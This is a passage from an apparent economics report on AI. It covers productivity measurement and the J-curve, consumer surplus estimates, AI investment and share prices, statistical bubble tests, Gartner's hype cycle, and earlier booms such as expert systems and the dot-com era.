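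A better measure for this purpose is *total factor productivity*, the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and equipment. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that also adjusts for firms working their staff and machines harder in good times. Slok uses this series and sees no lift from AI in it. The series removes some other explanations for a rise, but it is still a single number for the whole country, with no comparison group.

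Researchers trying to detect AI's effect in national data would do better to compare similar firms or industries that adopted it at different times. A national boost of one percentage point a year would be hard to miss if it lasted several years, but a boost of 0.2 points could go unnoticed for a decade.

### The productivity paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow summed up the productivity paradox: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity ..." Fortune (2026) reports that Slok applied the remark to AI in February 2026 and said "Maybe not" to the idea that the gains would just take time to arrive.

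Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed that idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A technology with many uses, such as electricity in factories, pays off only after firms redesign their work around it. They have to retrain people, rewrite procedures and clean up data. This work produces something valuable, but statisticians mostly record the hours spent on it and not the result. Measured productivity therefore falls or grows too slowly at first and rises later, so its graph looks like the letter J.

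A hypothetical insurance office illustrates the effect. It has 100 employees who work 160,000 hours a year and sell $16 million of services, or $100 an hour. They spend 10% of their hours reorganizing the office in the first year with AI and 5% in the second. Once the new procedures are in place, they get more done in each hour they spend on customers.

| Year | Hours for customers | Hours reorganizing | Sales per hour spent on customers | Measured productivity (sales ÷ all hours) | Productivity if reorganizing counts as output |
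|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 160,000 | 0 | $100 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 1 | 144,000 | 16,000 | $100 | $90.00 | $100.00 |
| 2 | 152,000 | 8,000 | $104 | $98.80 | $103.80 |
| 3 | 160,000 | 0 | $108 | $108.00 | $108.00 |

The last column values an hour of reorganizing at $100, the amount that hour would have earned from customers before AI. In the first year, measured productivity drops by 10 percent although nobody works less effectively. By the end of the second year, the office has given up about $1.8 million in sales. From the third year it gains $1.28 million a year, so it recovers the loss about five months into the fourth year. An evaluator who looked at the accounts after 18 months would conclude that AI had failed.

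The official figures then overstate the gains from the technology in the third year. The office produces $108 an hour partly because of the 24,000 hours it spent on new procedures, just as a factory produces more after buying a machine. Statisticians would subtract the machine's contribution before attributing the rest to higher productivity, but they do not subtract the contribution of the procedures.

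Some of the Danish evidence fits this account. The workers were spending time fitting AI into their workplaces, and Humlum and Vestergaard think some organizations may be at the bottom of a J-curve. But the same evidence fits a less hopeful explanation, that checking AI output will always take up working time. In the example, the reorganizing stops after two years. If the office instead had to spend a tenth of its hours checking output permanently, productivity would settle at 0.9 × 108 = $97.20 an hour, below where it started.

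The J-curve could excuse any absence of gains, because a believer can always answer that the upturn has yet to come. It becomes a testable explanation only if its supporters say in advance what would count against it. At least three observations would:

- Firms that reorganized early do no better than similar firms that started later. If companies that finished reorganizing in 2024 have no measured advantage by 2028, delay is no longer a good explanation for them.
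- The hours are missing. If staff in an office save 2.8 percent of their time and output does not change, reorganizing would have to absorb about an hour a week per person. A time diary could show whether it does.
- Gains fail to appear even where a tool needs no reorganizing. An assistant that only suggests replies to customers should pay off within months, as it did in the customer-support study, and the J-curve cannot excuse one that does not.

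Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate the size of the hidden investment partly from share prices, reasoning that a company worth far more than its buildings and machines must own assets that its accounts leave out. If investors are too optimistic about AI, this method would count assets that do not exist.

### Benefits that the accounts leave out

National accounts value most things at what people pay for them, so they largely miss what people get from a free chatbot. They can even record a benefit as a loss. Suppose a family used to pay a translator $60 to put a letter from a school into Portuguese and now has a chatbot do it for nothing. The family is $60 better off, while the translator's $60 disappears from national output. (The translator is worse off, which the family's gain does not show.)

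Economists call the value a buyer gets beyond the price *consumer surplus*. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had given Americans a surplus of about $97 billion in 2024. They offered people a choice between keeping generative AI and giving it up for a month in return for a sum of money, and varied the sum. Someone who turns down $50 but accepts $100 values a month of access at somewhere between the two. The average was about $98 a month, which they multiplied by 12 months and about 82 million users.

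The method improves on asking people whether they like AI because it gives an amount of money that researchers can compare across products and track over time. It also covers pleasure, curiosity and convenience, which company accounts do not include.

It measures perceived value, however. Someone who values an hour of free time at $20 and believes that a chatbot saves five hours a month would ask for $100 to give it up for a month. If the chatbot saves only one hour, the benefit is $20 and the estimate is five times too high. Yu and colleagues found that people made this kind of error when judging small tasks. People who underrate the help they get would ask for too little.

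The average can also mislead. If nine people would give up AI for $20 each and a tenth person wants $800, the average is $98, about five times what most of the group would accept. People also usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so a user who wants $98 to stop using a chatbot may refuse to pay $20 a month for it and be sincere in both answers. People have little reason to think hard about a hypothetical offer, so researchers get better answers if they pay some participants and make them go without AI.

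Adding up the amounts people say they would need to be paid to stop using AI leaves out how their use affects one another. A job applicant may want a lot of money to stop using AI for cover letters while rivals still use it. If all the applicants stopped, each would have about the same chance of getting the job as before, so the sum overstates what the group would lose. It also leaves out effects on other people, such as the time a teacher spends working out which essays a chatbot wrote.

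Researchers could test how much of the $98 comes from misjudgment by paying a random group to go without AI for a month and then repeating the offer. People who had overrated AI would then accept less, and those who had forgotten how long tasks such as tax forms take without it would ask for more.

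## Investment and share prices: how speculative money affects adoption

Share prices reflect what investors expect AI to earn, which may differ from what company accounts show it has earned so far. Some investors make *speculative investments*, buying an asset mainly because they expect its price to rise, whatever income it earns now. Investors' money pays for much of the cheap and free AI that people use, so it can raise adoption before anyone knows whether the products are worth what they cost to supply.

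### The scale in late 2026

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. The total combines $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet started with $1.9 trillion of other orders. Some of the leases run for 30 years, so the total is not a yearly budget. It includes some spending unrelated to data centers, such as on Meta's consumer hardware. It leaves out existing leases and debt, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026).

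Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending (money for buildings and equipment) in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The four companies' plans total up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on running and expanding the business than it brings in.

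Anthropic's initial public offering in November was the largest on record. The company and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including 147 million that the banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic received about $92 billion before fees. On the first day the price passed $111, then closed at $97.17 (Phillips, 2026, *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*). Within a week it had fallen below $83, but by December 4 it was about 45 percent above the offer price. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, considers these two weeks a poor basis for judging the offering.

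Professional investors had become warier just before the flotation. Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers, who oversee $461 billion, between November 6 and 12 (东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查*, 2026). The share who said companies were overinvesting in AI exceeded the share who said they were underinvesting by a record 38 percentage points. Thirty-four percent of the managers named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to the world economy, up from 23 percent in October (Kommersant's *Bank of America*, 2026).

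Among these managers, those holding more technology shares than their benchmark still outnumbered those holding less, but the gap fell from 37 percentage points to 12 in a month, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). A manager can think that cloud companies spend too much and still want shares in the chipmakers that receive the money. The survey also found that 52 percent expected at least one of the largest AI infrastructure companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

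### Two theories of booms

High prices can be reasonable when nobody yet knows how good a new technology is. Pástor and Veronesi make this argument in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), which builds on their earlier research on uncertain growth. A standard formula for the value of a share is

P = D ÷ (r − g)

where D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the growth rate of the dividend. With a dividend of $1, a required return of 8 percent and certain growth of 3 percent, the share is worth 1 ÷ 0.05 = $20. If growth could equally well turn out to be 1 or 5 percent, the share is worth either $14.29 or $33.33, and the average is $23.81. Expected growth is still 3 percent, but uncertainty has raised the price by 19 percent, because fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away.

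The price falls back to $20 once investors learn that growth will be 3 percent, although this is no worse than they expected on average. Pástor and Veronesi give another reason for prices to fall. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt only its own investors, who can spread that risk across other holdings. Once the whole economy depends on it, investors cannot avoid the risk and require a higher return. If the required return rises from 8 to 9 percent, the $20 share falls to $16.67. The economy adopts the technology widely only if early results are good, so in this theory adoption can keep growing while share prices fall.

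Prices can also rise because investors disagree. In *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003), Scheinkman and Xiong assume that investors trust their own information too much and cannot easily bet against a share. Suppose two groups of investors both think today that a share is worth $100. Next year each group will think it worth either $120 or $80, with equal and independent chances. Whoever is more optimistic next year will set the price, because the doubters can only sell what they own. The price will be $80 only if both groups turn pessimistic, which has a probability of one in four, so today's buyers can expect to sell for

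0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = $110

They will therefore pay up to $110 for a share that both groups think is worth $100. (The example ignores interest.) The extra $10 is the value of being able to sell to someone more optimistic, and it doesn't have to come from the company's customers.

This theory does not directly address whether a product works. It links share prices to adoption through the company's spending. A company with an overpriced share can raise capital cheaply and spend it on free offers. If the price falls, the offers end, and so does the use that depended on them. The two theories therefore differ most in what they predict after a fall in prices. Adoption should continue if the price had been high because of reasonable uncertainty, but use that depended on cheap capital should shrink if disagreement had kept the price high.

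The disagreement theory also predicts lower prices when more shares come onto the market, because less optimistic people then have to hold some of them. Anthropic sold only about 6 to 8 percent of its shares. The percentage depends on the company's first-day value, which was about $1.3 trillion according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) and about $1.75 trillion according to an Associated Press report. The two estimates probably differ in how they count shares owed to staff. Early owners usually have to wait some months before selling. Phillips points out that the rocket and AI company SpaceX, which went public in June, had fallen 14 percent from its first-day close, with up to 797.6 million more shares due to become available on December 8.

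Six months after listing, shares from five of the six largest technology IPOs since Facebook's were also below their first-day close, according to Phillips. That fits the theory, but six companies are a small sample, and investors who bought at the offer price did better than those who bought at the first-day close.

### How investors' money reaches users

Investors can pay for part of a product's cost. Suppose an AI assistant costs $50 a month to supply, sells for $20 and saves a designer $35 worth of work. She is right to buy it, because she gains $15 a month, but the company loses $30, so together they are $15 worse off. If the company later charges $50, she should cancel, even though the assistant is still just as useful to her. If the cost of supplying it fell below $35, the company could set a price that benefits both sides, and AI companies are betting that costs will fall.

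The clearest evidence of such a subsidy is Sam Altman's statement in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because subscribers used it more than expected. A company's overall losses are weaker evidence, because a company that earns money on every answer can still make a loss if it spends heavily on training its next model. Anthropic, for example, lost $42 billion in 2025 while its revenue grew twelvefold, according to Tangermann. Its switch to usage-based charges for business customers, which helped exhaust Uber's AI budget, suggests that flat fees had hidden some of the cost of heavy use.

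A free plan is the largest possible price cut, and it can require outside money when few people pay, even if each user costs little. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million consumer subscribers, or about 17 non-paying users for every subscriber. If, hypothetically, each free user cost $1 a month and each subscriber brought in $12 after their own costs, the company would lose $5 a month on every group of 18 users. Advertising could replace some of the outside money, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in 2026.

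Investors also fund marketing, and sales and marketing made up about a sixth of OpenAI's total spending in 2025. An investor-funded campaign is a weak signal of quality, and its effect on adoption is hard to separate from that of better models. Advertising is also cheap compared with computing. Anthropic's estimated $21 million of television ads in early 2026 equals about 0.02 percent of what it raised in November.

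Share prices put pressure on companies that buy AI as well as those that sell it. In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64 percent said that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. IBM sells AI services and benefits from that fear, but the executives were admitting something unflattering about themselves. In *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, Stringham (2026), a consultant who helps mid-sized companies use AI, writes that too many budgets start from press releases and a fear of falling behind, and that executives handed out chatbot licences as if access alone would change how their companies work.

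Investors may have influenced the payments company Klarna's decision to adopt AI. Klarna promoted its use of AI to cut customer-service costs while preparing to go public in 2025. That year, its chief executive acknowledged that the push had gone too far and planned to hire people again. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to publicize such savings, but Klarna also had an ordinary business reason to cut costs, so the timing does not prove that investors caused the decision.

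Investor pressure can also reduce adoption. Torsten Slok argues that companies will slow their AI spending if they don't see returns quickly (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype*). He expects returns outside the technology sector to take longer than share prices imply, because regulation, data protection and changes to workflows slow companies down. A board that bought AI in 2025 to please shareholders could cancel it in 2027 for the same reason, without having measured whether it helped.

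### Suppliers that invest in their customers

A supplier can also give a customer the money to buy its products. Suppose a cloud company sells $40 billion of computing a year. It invests $5 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the cloud company's computing. The developer's customers pay it $1 billion for the resulting service.

| | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
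| Cloud company's reported sales | $40 billion | $45 billion |
| Cloud company's sales that it did not fund itself | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| What the developer's customers pay | $0 | $1 billion |
| Cloud company's value at eight times sales | $320 billion | $360 billion |

Reported sales grow by 12.5 percent, which an investor might take as evidence of $5 billion of new demand for AI, although people who use the AI have paid only $1 billion. The cloud company gets its $5 billion investment back as sales, but has to pay perhaps $3 billion to run the computers. It can still report a $2 billion profit on the sale because its accounts treat the investment as an asset, not a cost. If the market values the company at eight times its sales, the deal adds $40 billion to the total value of its shares.

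The developer can also sell its service very cheaply, because the cloud company has paid for the computing. Low prices attract users, and user growth supports both companies' share prices. These arrangements can be honest, just as carmakers can honestly lend money to car buyers. The cloud company will have made a good investment if the developer later earns enough from its own customers.

In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which would run on Nvidia's chips. Even if Anthropic spent the full $15 billion on this computing, it would need another $15 billion from other investors or from customers. A month earlier the chipmaker AMD had granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI bought AMD's chips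 and AMD's share price rose. OpenAI therefore profits if its own order raises AMD's share price.

Such deals make it harder to judge demand from order books. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, suggest tracing the investments and purchase commitments between suppliers and customers, but have not done this themselves. They expect the greatest risk where spending relies on customers whose own income depends on further AI spending elsewhere. An outsider tracing these links would need to find the final customers and subtract any money the suppliers had given them.

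Circular deals are unlikely to account for most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Their combined run rate of more than $70 billion in May came from selling AI to others, while the money that suppliers invest in them is recorded as capital, not revenue. But some of their customers are start-ups that also rely on investors' money, so the revenue still partly depends on the investment boom.

### From usage figures to share prices

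Growth in usage also attracts investment. Chittum (2026) reports in *Wall Street calls Anthropic 'a steal' and 'generational opportunity'* that analysts who recommended Anthropic's shares in November called the company the clearest public way to invest in advanced AI "at the start of a very large adoption curve". In May, Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion was nearly 14 times the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI, so most of it depended on future customers.

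To estimate a share price from a user count, an analyst has to guess how many users will pay, how much and for how long. A service with 100 million users that charges $240 a year would earn $1.2 billion a year if 5 percent of them subscribed and $3.6 billion if 15 percent did. At ten times revenue, it would be worth $12 billion or $36 billion, so an accurate user count does little to settle its value.

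When investors value companies by their number of users, companies have a reason to buy users at a loss. In the earlier example of a holdout test, a free offer cost $600,000 and attracted 40,000 users, of whom only 4,000 stayed because of it. If investors value each user at $300, the offer appears to add $12 million to the company's value. Those 4,000 users would be worth $1.2 million, and the other $10.8 million would disappear when investors saw how many people left. Until then, the company could sell shares at the higher price and use the money for another offer. Investors can protect themselves by asking how many users remain and are paying some months after an offer ends.

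Tokenmaxxing can raise valuations in the same way, because the company that sells the tokens earns revenue even from useless requests. An investor who expects a customer to double its token use next year may be extrapolating from use that was inflated by a ranking the customer has since deleted.

### What a new name is worth

Researchers can measure the effect of an announcement on a share price with an *event study*. They estimate how much the price would have moved without the announcement, usually from how the rest of the market moved, and subtract this from the actual movement. If a share rises 10 percent over ten days in which similar shares rise 2 percent, the *abnormal return* is 8 percent.

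*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that adopted internet-style names, such as those ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares earned abnormal returns averaging about 74 percent over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet, and it did not reverse in the period studied. *Managerial Actions in Response to a Market Downturn* (2005), a follow-up by Rau, Cooper and others, found that companies dropping such names after the crash also gained, with abnormal returns of about 64 percent over 60 days.

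Companies with and without internet business had similar gains, which is hard to explain by anything the companies had learned about their own prospects. But small companies make up much of such a sample, and a little trading can move their prices a long way, so few shareholders may have been able to sell at the higher price. A company may also change its name when it has other good news.

Blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, produced similar jumps. In December 2017 the soft-drink maker Long Island Iced Tea announced that it would rename itself Long Blockchain, and its share price nearly tripled in a day. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng, De Franco and colleagues, 2019) examined companies' first official announcements about blockchain. Share prices rose strongly even for companies with only vague plans, especially when the price of bitcoin was rising, but those gains largely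 reversed within about a month.

The best-known evidence for AI comes from single cases. In April 2026 the struggling shoe company Allbirds said it would start renting out computing power for AI and rename itself NewBird AI, and its share price rose several-fold in a day. An AI announcement can also move other companies' shares. In February 2026 Algorhythm Holdings, a tiny company that used to make karaoke machines, said its AI let freight companies handle far more loads without more staff, and the shares of much larger American trucking and logistics companies fell sharply.

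These cases probably exaggerate the typical effect, because companies whose share prices did not move after a name change rarely get written about. An event study of AI name changes would need to include every company that made one, and should separate companies that already sold AI from those that did not. If both groups gained equally, as in the internet study, investors would be paying for the label. That would contrast with the television experiment, in which the words "artificial intelligence" put shoppers off. A company could then profit by telling shareholders about its AI without mentioning it to customers.

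### Tests for a bubble

Statistical tests can look for a bubble in the pattern of prices. The usual model, in simplified form, is

xₜ = μ + δ · xₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where xₜ is today's price, xₜ₋₁ is yesterday's, μ is a constant and uₜ is a random change. If δ equals 1, the price wanders without any tendency to speed up. If δ is greater than 1, growth feeds on itself, and economists call the price *explosive*. At δ = 1.01, a gain doubles in about 70 trading days without any further news. Researchers repeat the test as each day's price arrives and date the start of a bubble from when the evidence for explosive growth passes a threshold.

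Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, applied two such tests to 12 companies. The older test assumes that price volatility is constant, so it can mistake a turbulent period for explosive growth, while their own version allows volatility to change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, tested the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies. They ran a standard test and a version that first removes the price growth that productivity, investment in information technology and patents would explain.

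| Test | Late 1990s Nasdaq | AI era |
|---|---|---|
| Older test, steady volatility | Explosive from June 1995 to September 2000 | 11 of 12 companies explosive, 2022–2026 |
| Sarkar and Wells's test, changing volatility | Explosive from April 1995 to September 2000 | 6 of 12 companies explosive, 2022–2026; Nasdaq not explosive, 2020–2026 |
| Standard test in Chen and colleagues | Explosive in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000 | Nasdaq below the threshold |
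| Technology-adjusted test in Chen and colleagues | Explosive from December 1999 to March 2000 | Nasdaq not explosive in the main version, 2020–2025 |

Sarkar and Wells's test flags six companies: Alphabet and five suppliers of chips or AI software, namely Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and Palantir. The episodes at Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still under way when the data ended in early 2026. Some of the six may be false alarms, because the threshold wrongly flags about one ordinary company in ten, so a single pass over 12 such companies would flag about one on average. When Sarkar and Wells estimated δ with a 95 percent confidence interval, only Micron's interval lay entirely above 1.

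A price can also be explosive without being too high. The test dates Nvidia's episode from November 2023 to September 2024, but Sarkar and Wells report that its share price was $147 in November 2024, up from $18 in January 2023. The "collapse" in September was therefore the end of acceleration, not a crash. Nvidia's earnings had also grown extremely fast, and a test that uses only prices cannot show whether investors were speculating or reacting to those earnings.

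Chen and colleagues simulated prices for a useful new technology without speculation. The standard test for bubbles still found one in 93 to 100 percent of the simulations, when it should have done so in 5 percent. After adjusting for technology, they found that from 2020 to 2025 the Nasdaq was on average about 17 percent below the level their model predicts.

Chen and colleagues' negative result is only weak evidence that AI shares are fairly priced, because their test adjusts for investment in information technology, which a boom increases. If speculation pays for data centers, the adjustment treats them as a sound reason for high prices and removes part of the bubble. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their result does not prove that speculation is absent. The adjusted test also barely detected the dot-com bubble. Its statistic was 1.95, above the lenient 10 percent threshold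 of 1.92 but below the usual 5 percent threshold of 2.18, and the test missed the bubble altogether when they changed the training period. For AI, the main version gave −0.28, far below any threshold, but adding general economic data raised the statistic to 2.06, just above the 10 percent threshold of 1.99.

The tests also give different results for individual companies. Chen and colleagues found signs of unexplained explosiveness at Tesla and Apple, but Sarkar and Wells's test flagged neither company for the AI era. Neither study covers the flotations and price swings of the summer and autumn of 2026.

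Wang and Chen argue that no single test can settle whether AI is a bubble. They propose combining five kinds of evidence, including company valuations, price patterns, measures of hype and whether data centers pay for themselves. They have not run these tests, but they judge from published evidence that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts, most likely among start-ups, simple applications and speculative data centers. They expect weaker signs of a bubble at profitable chip companies, where Sarkar and Wells found the most. The two views are compatible if those companies' share prices rose with their earnings, because Wang and Chen's approach would account for earnings and a price test does not.

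### The case that demand is real

The main reply to talk of a bubble is that AI companies cannot build fast enough to meet demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in the summer that even $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 would not meet the demand for cloud computing (金融界's *AI基建竞赛持续升温*, 2026). He compared current spending to the early years of Amazon's cloud business, which also needed heavy investment before it paid off. Buyers are also already paying for the equipment, and Wang and Chen cite Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, of which $75.2 billion came from data centers.

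Nvidia's sales show that cloud companies want chips, but most of those companies are the ones whose spending worries fund managers. Their orders are evidence of demand from AI's users only if those users eventually pay. Wang and Chen add that customers may place duplicate orders during a shortage to be sure of getting chips, then cancel the extras when supply improves.

A shortage also depends on the price. If a bakery spends $4 baking each loaf and sells it for $1, it will run out every morning, and the queue will not show how many people would pay $4. AI companies could learn more about demand by raising prices and seeing how much use remains. Revenue from usage-based charges is better evidence of demand than a waiting list, because customers pay more as they use more.

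Wang and Chen give a simple condition for whether the investment pays. In each year, AI revenue has to be at least

(capital spending ÷ useful life) + running costs + (required return × invested capital)

If the $740 billion planned for 2026 buys equipment that lasts five years, and investors require an 8 percent return, first-year revenue must reach $207 billion (740 ÷ 5 + 0.08 × 740) before the cost of electricity and staff. If the equipment lasts only three years, revenue must reach $306 billion. Both figures are far above the combined annualized revenue of more than $70 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic had in May. The comparison is too harsh in some respects, since part of the spending is unrelated to AI and the large technology companies also earn money from AI through search, advertising and their own cloud services. Even so, real and fast-growing demand may still be too small for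 the planned investment.

### Useful products and overpriced shares

A company's shares can be overpriced even if its product is excellent, because shareholders benefit only from what the company can charge. Suppose a bookkeeping assistant saves each of a million small firms $1,000 a year. Investors expect its maker to charge each firm $500 a year and collect $500 million. Then rivals release equally good assistants and the price falls to $100, so the company collects $100 million a year even if it keeps every customer. Its shares may lose most of their value, but each firm now gains $900 a year instead of $500.

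A change in share price is weak evidence of how much a product helps, and a rise is no reason for an office to buy it. Share prices matter to users mainly when a provider depends on investors to cover its costs. A firm that plans to build its work around such a provider's product can check whether it would still be worth buying at a price that covered those costs, and how easily the firm could move its files to another provider.

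## Earlier technology booms: what past cases and the hype cycle model show

People who expect AI shares to fall often say the technology will recover afterwards, as the internet did after 2000. The best-known version of this idea is the *hype cycle*, a curve that Gartner has published since 1995 and that many technology investors treat as a rule. Older booms can be used to test it, because enough time has passed to see who lost money and whether people kept using the technology.

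### The five phases

The curve shows how much attention a technology gets over time. It shoots up, drops, climbs again more slowly and levels off. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, divide it into phases:

- *Trigger*: a breakthrough, a demonstration or even a press release attracts publicity, usually before a usable product exists.
- *Peak of inflated expectations*: start-ups multiply and the press is enthusiastic, but almost nobody has adopted the technology.
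- *Trough of disillusionment*: early trials fail publicly, suppliers merge or close, and the press loses interest.
- *Slope of enlightenment*: better products appear and companies learn where they help. Adoption often starts this phase well below 5 percent.
- *Plateau of productivity*: mainstream use begins, at about 30 percent of the intended audience.

Most technologies supposedly take five to eight years to complete the cycle, fast ones two to four, and slow ones one or two decades. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by what Linden and Fenn call a "consensus assessment of hype and maturity", so the positions are judgments. Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) quotes Jackie Fenn, who devised the model, calling it "really an observation". Gartner now advertises a hype cycle as "an objective map", which is hard to reconcile with placement by consensus.

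Linden and Fenn say that most technologies "inevitably" follow the hype cycle, but they also list many exceptions. Fast-moving technologies can skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies go through enthusiasm and disappointment repeatedly, "ghosts" work but interest too few people, and others become obsolete before they mature. With so many exceptions, almost any history fits the model. In 2003 Linden and Fenn classed AI as a phoenix and video on demand as a ghost, four years before Netflix started streaming films.

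### Do technologies follow the curve?

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's 2003 to 2009 charts for the energy industry, which covered 46 technologies. For three of them (tidal power, solar cells and power from gasified coal), they compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. The results led them to "strongly criticize" the method and urge Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own data and also found inconsistencies.

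Venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of the roughly 200 technologies on them, only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved along the curve even roughly as expected. More than 50 appeared in only one year.

The Economist extended Mullany's count in 2024. In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, it estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again. Together the two figures imply that only about half of technologies ever enter the trough. If 20 in 100 complete the cycle, and they are the four in ten that recover, then 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 must have fallen in. Thirty of those stay down, and the other 50 either spread without a slump or never get that far. (This assumes that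 every technology that recovers also reaches wide use.)

These counts are rough, because technologies can leave the charts by succeeding or by failing. BigDATAwire lists generative AI among the technologies that Gartner included on a 2024 chart and dropped in 2025, perhaps because it was no longer new. Technologies can also enter the charts late or move backward. The technology writer David Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the slope. Cloud AI services slid from the slope back into the trough in 2024, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud AI Services Slide Back to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024).

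The hype cycle has already been a poor guide to the use of generative AI. 404 Media's *generative ai hype cycle is hitting trough of disillusionment* reports Gartner's June 2024 judgment that the technology had passed its peak and in most cases had yet to deliver the expected business value. ChatGPT's user numbers have multiplied since then. Gartner may have been right that executives were disappointed, because the curve tracks expectations, but a buyer who took its judgment to mean that use would stall would have been badly wrong.

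AI agents fit the curve no better. Linden and Fenn describe a technology at the peak as having almost no users. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts agents at the peak, although 17 percent of organizations surveyed had already deployed them and more than 60 percent expected to within two years. Gartner (2026) also expects companies to cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027, but a company that runs cheap trials to learn which tools work should expect to cancel many of them.

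### Expert systems in the 1980s

The first commercial AI boom sold *expert systems*, programs that applied rules collected by interviewing specialists. For example, one rule might be that if a customer orders a second disk drive and the cabinet is full, the order needs another cabinet. Software Memories' *AI memories* reports that any product could handle tens of rules and a good one could handle hundreds, but thousands were difficult. Forecasters predicted a $4 billion market. Consultants had at first advised most companies to run only small experiments, but by 1987, a few years later, they were warning that the time to gain an advantage was limited.

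The most famous system, XCON, chose the parts for computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation. The company turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University after failing to write an ordinary program for the task. XCON went into service in 1981, and by the middle of the decade it configured almost every computer Digital sold and saved $25 million a year, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. Digital could count the orders and measure their accuracy, but the savings figure depends on an estimate of what the company would have spent without XCON.

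XCON's rules were expensive to keep up to date. According to *A History of AI*, 59 people maintained them and still could not keep up with Digital's changing products. Even so, if each person cost $100,000 a year, the total would have been about $6 million, a quarter of the estimated saving.

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) followed up expert systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications by telephoning the companies that had built them. Most had fallen out of use by 1992, and about a third were thriving. The market was roughly a tenth of the size forecast. Most of the losses happened because users had not accepted the system, its developers had left, nobody had planned for maintenance, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than because of technical or economic failure. The catalogue probably favoured systems that people were proud of, so the survival rate among all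 expert systems may have been lower than a third.

The makers of specialized AI computers did worse than the software. Firms such as Symbolics sold expensive machines designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun became fast enough to do the same work for less. Symbolics was laying off staff by May 1988 and later went bankrupt. Its customers could keep using AI software on another company's computers.

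Government funding also fell. The American defence research agency DARPA raised its yearly funding for expert systems to $5.2 million by 1988 and then cut it to $3 million, according to KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*. In *Implications for AI Research*, which compares that boom with the current one, Senator warns that a bust affects research as well as commercial investment. Companies still use the core idea of expert systems in what are now called *rules engines*, for example to decide which insurance claims a person must look at.

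### The dot-com boom

Internet use kept growing while investors lost large sums on internet companies. The Nasdaq peaked at 5,049 in March 2000 and had fallen 78 percent to 1,114 by October 2002. It took about 15 years to return to its peak. The Economist counts 135 large internet companies that failed, including the online shops Garden.com and Pets.com. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who used the internet rose from 52 percent in 2000 to 59 percent in 2002 and 68 percent in 2005. US online retail sales grew from about $28 billion in 2000 to $45 billion in 2002.

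Amazon's share price fell by more than 90 percent between late 1999 and the autumn of 2001, but its sales rose from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $3.9 billion in 2002. The fall in the share price gave customers no reason to stop buying as long as their orders arrived.

Telecom companies had also spent billions on fibre-optic cable, and much of it sat unused after the crash. Many of the companies and their lenders lost heavily, but later internet services could use the cable cheaply, so users benefited from part of what investors had lost. Most people also already paid for home internet access every month, so it did not depend on a subsidy that ended when the shares fell.

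### Factory electrification

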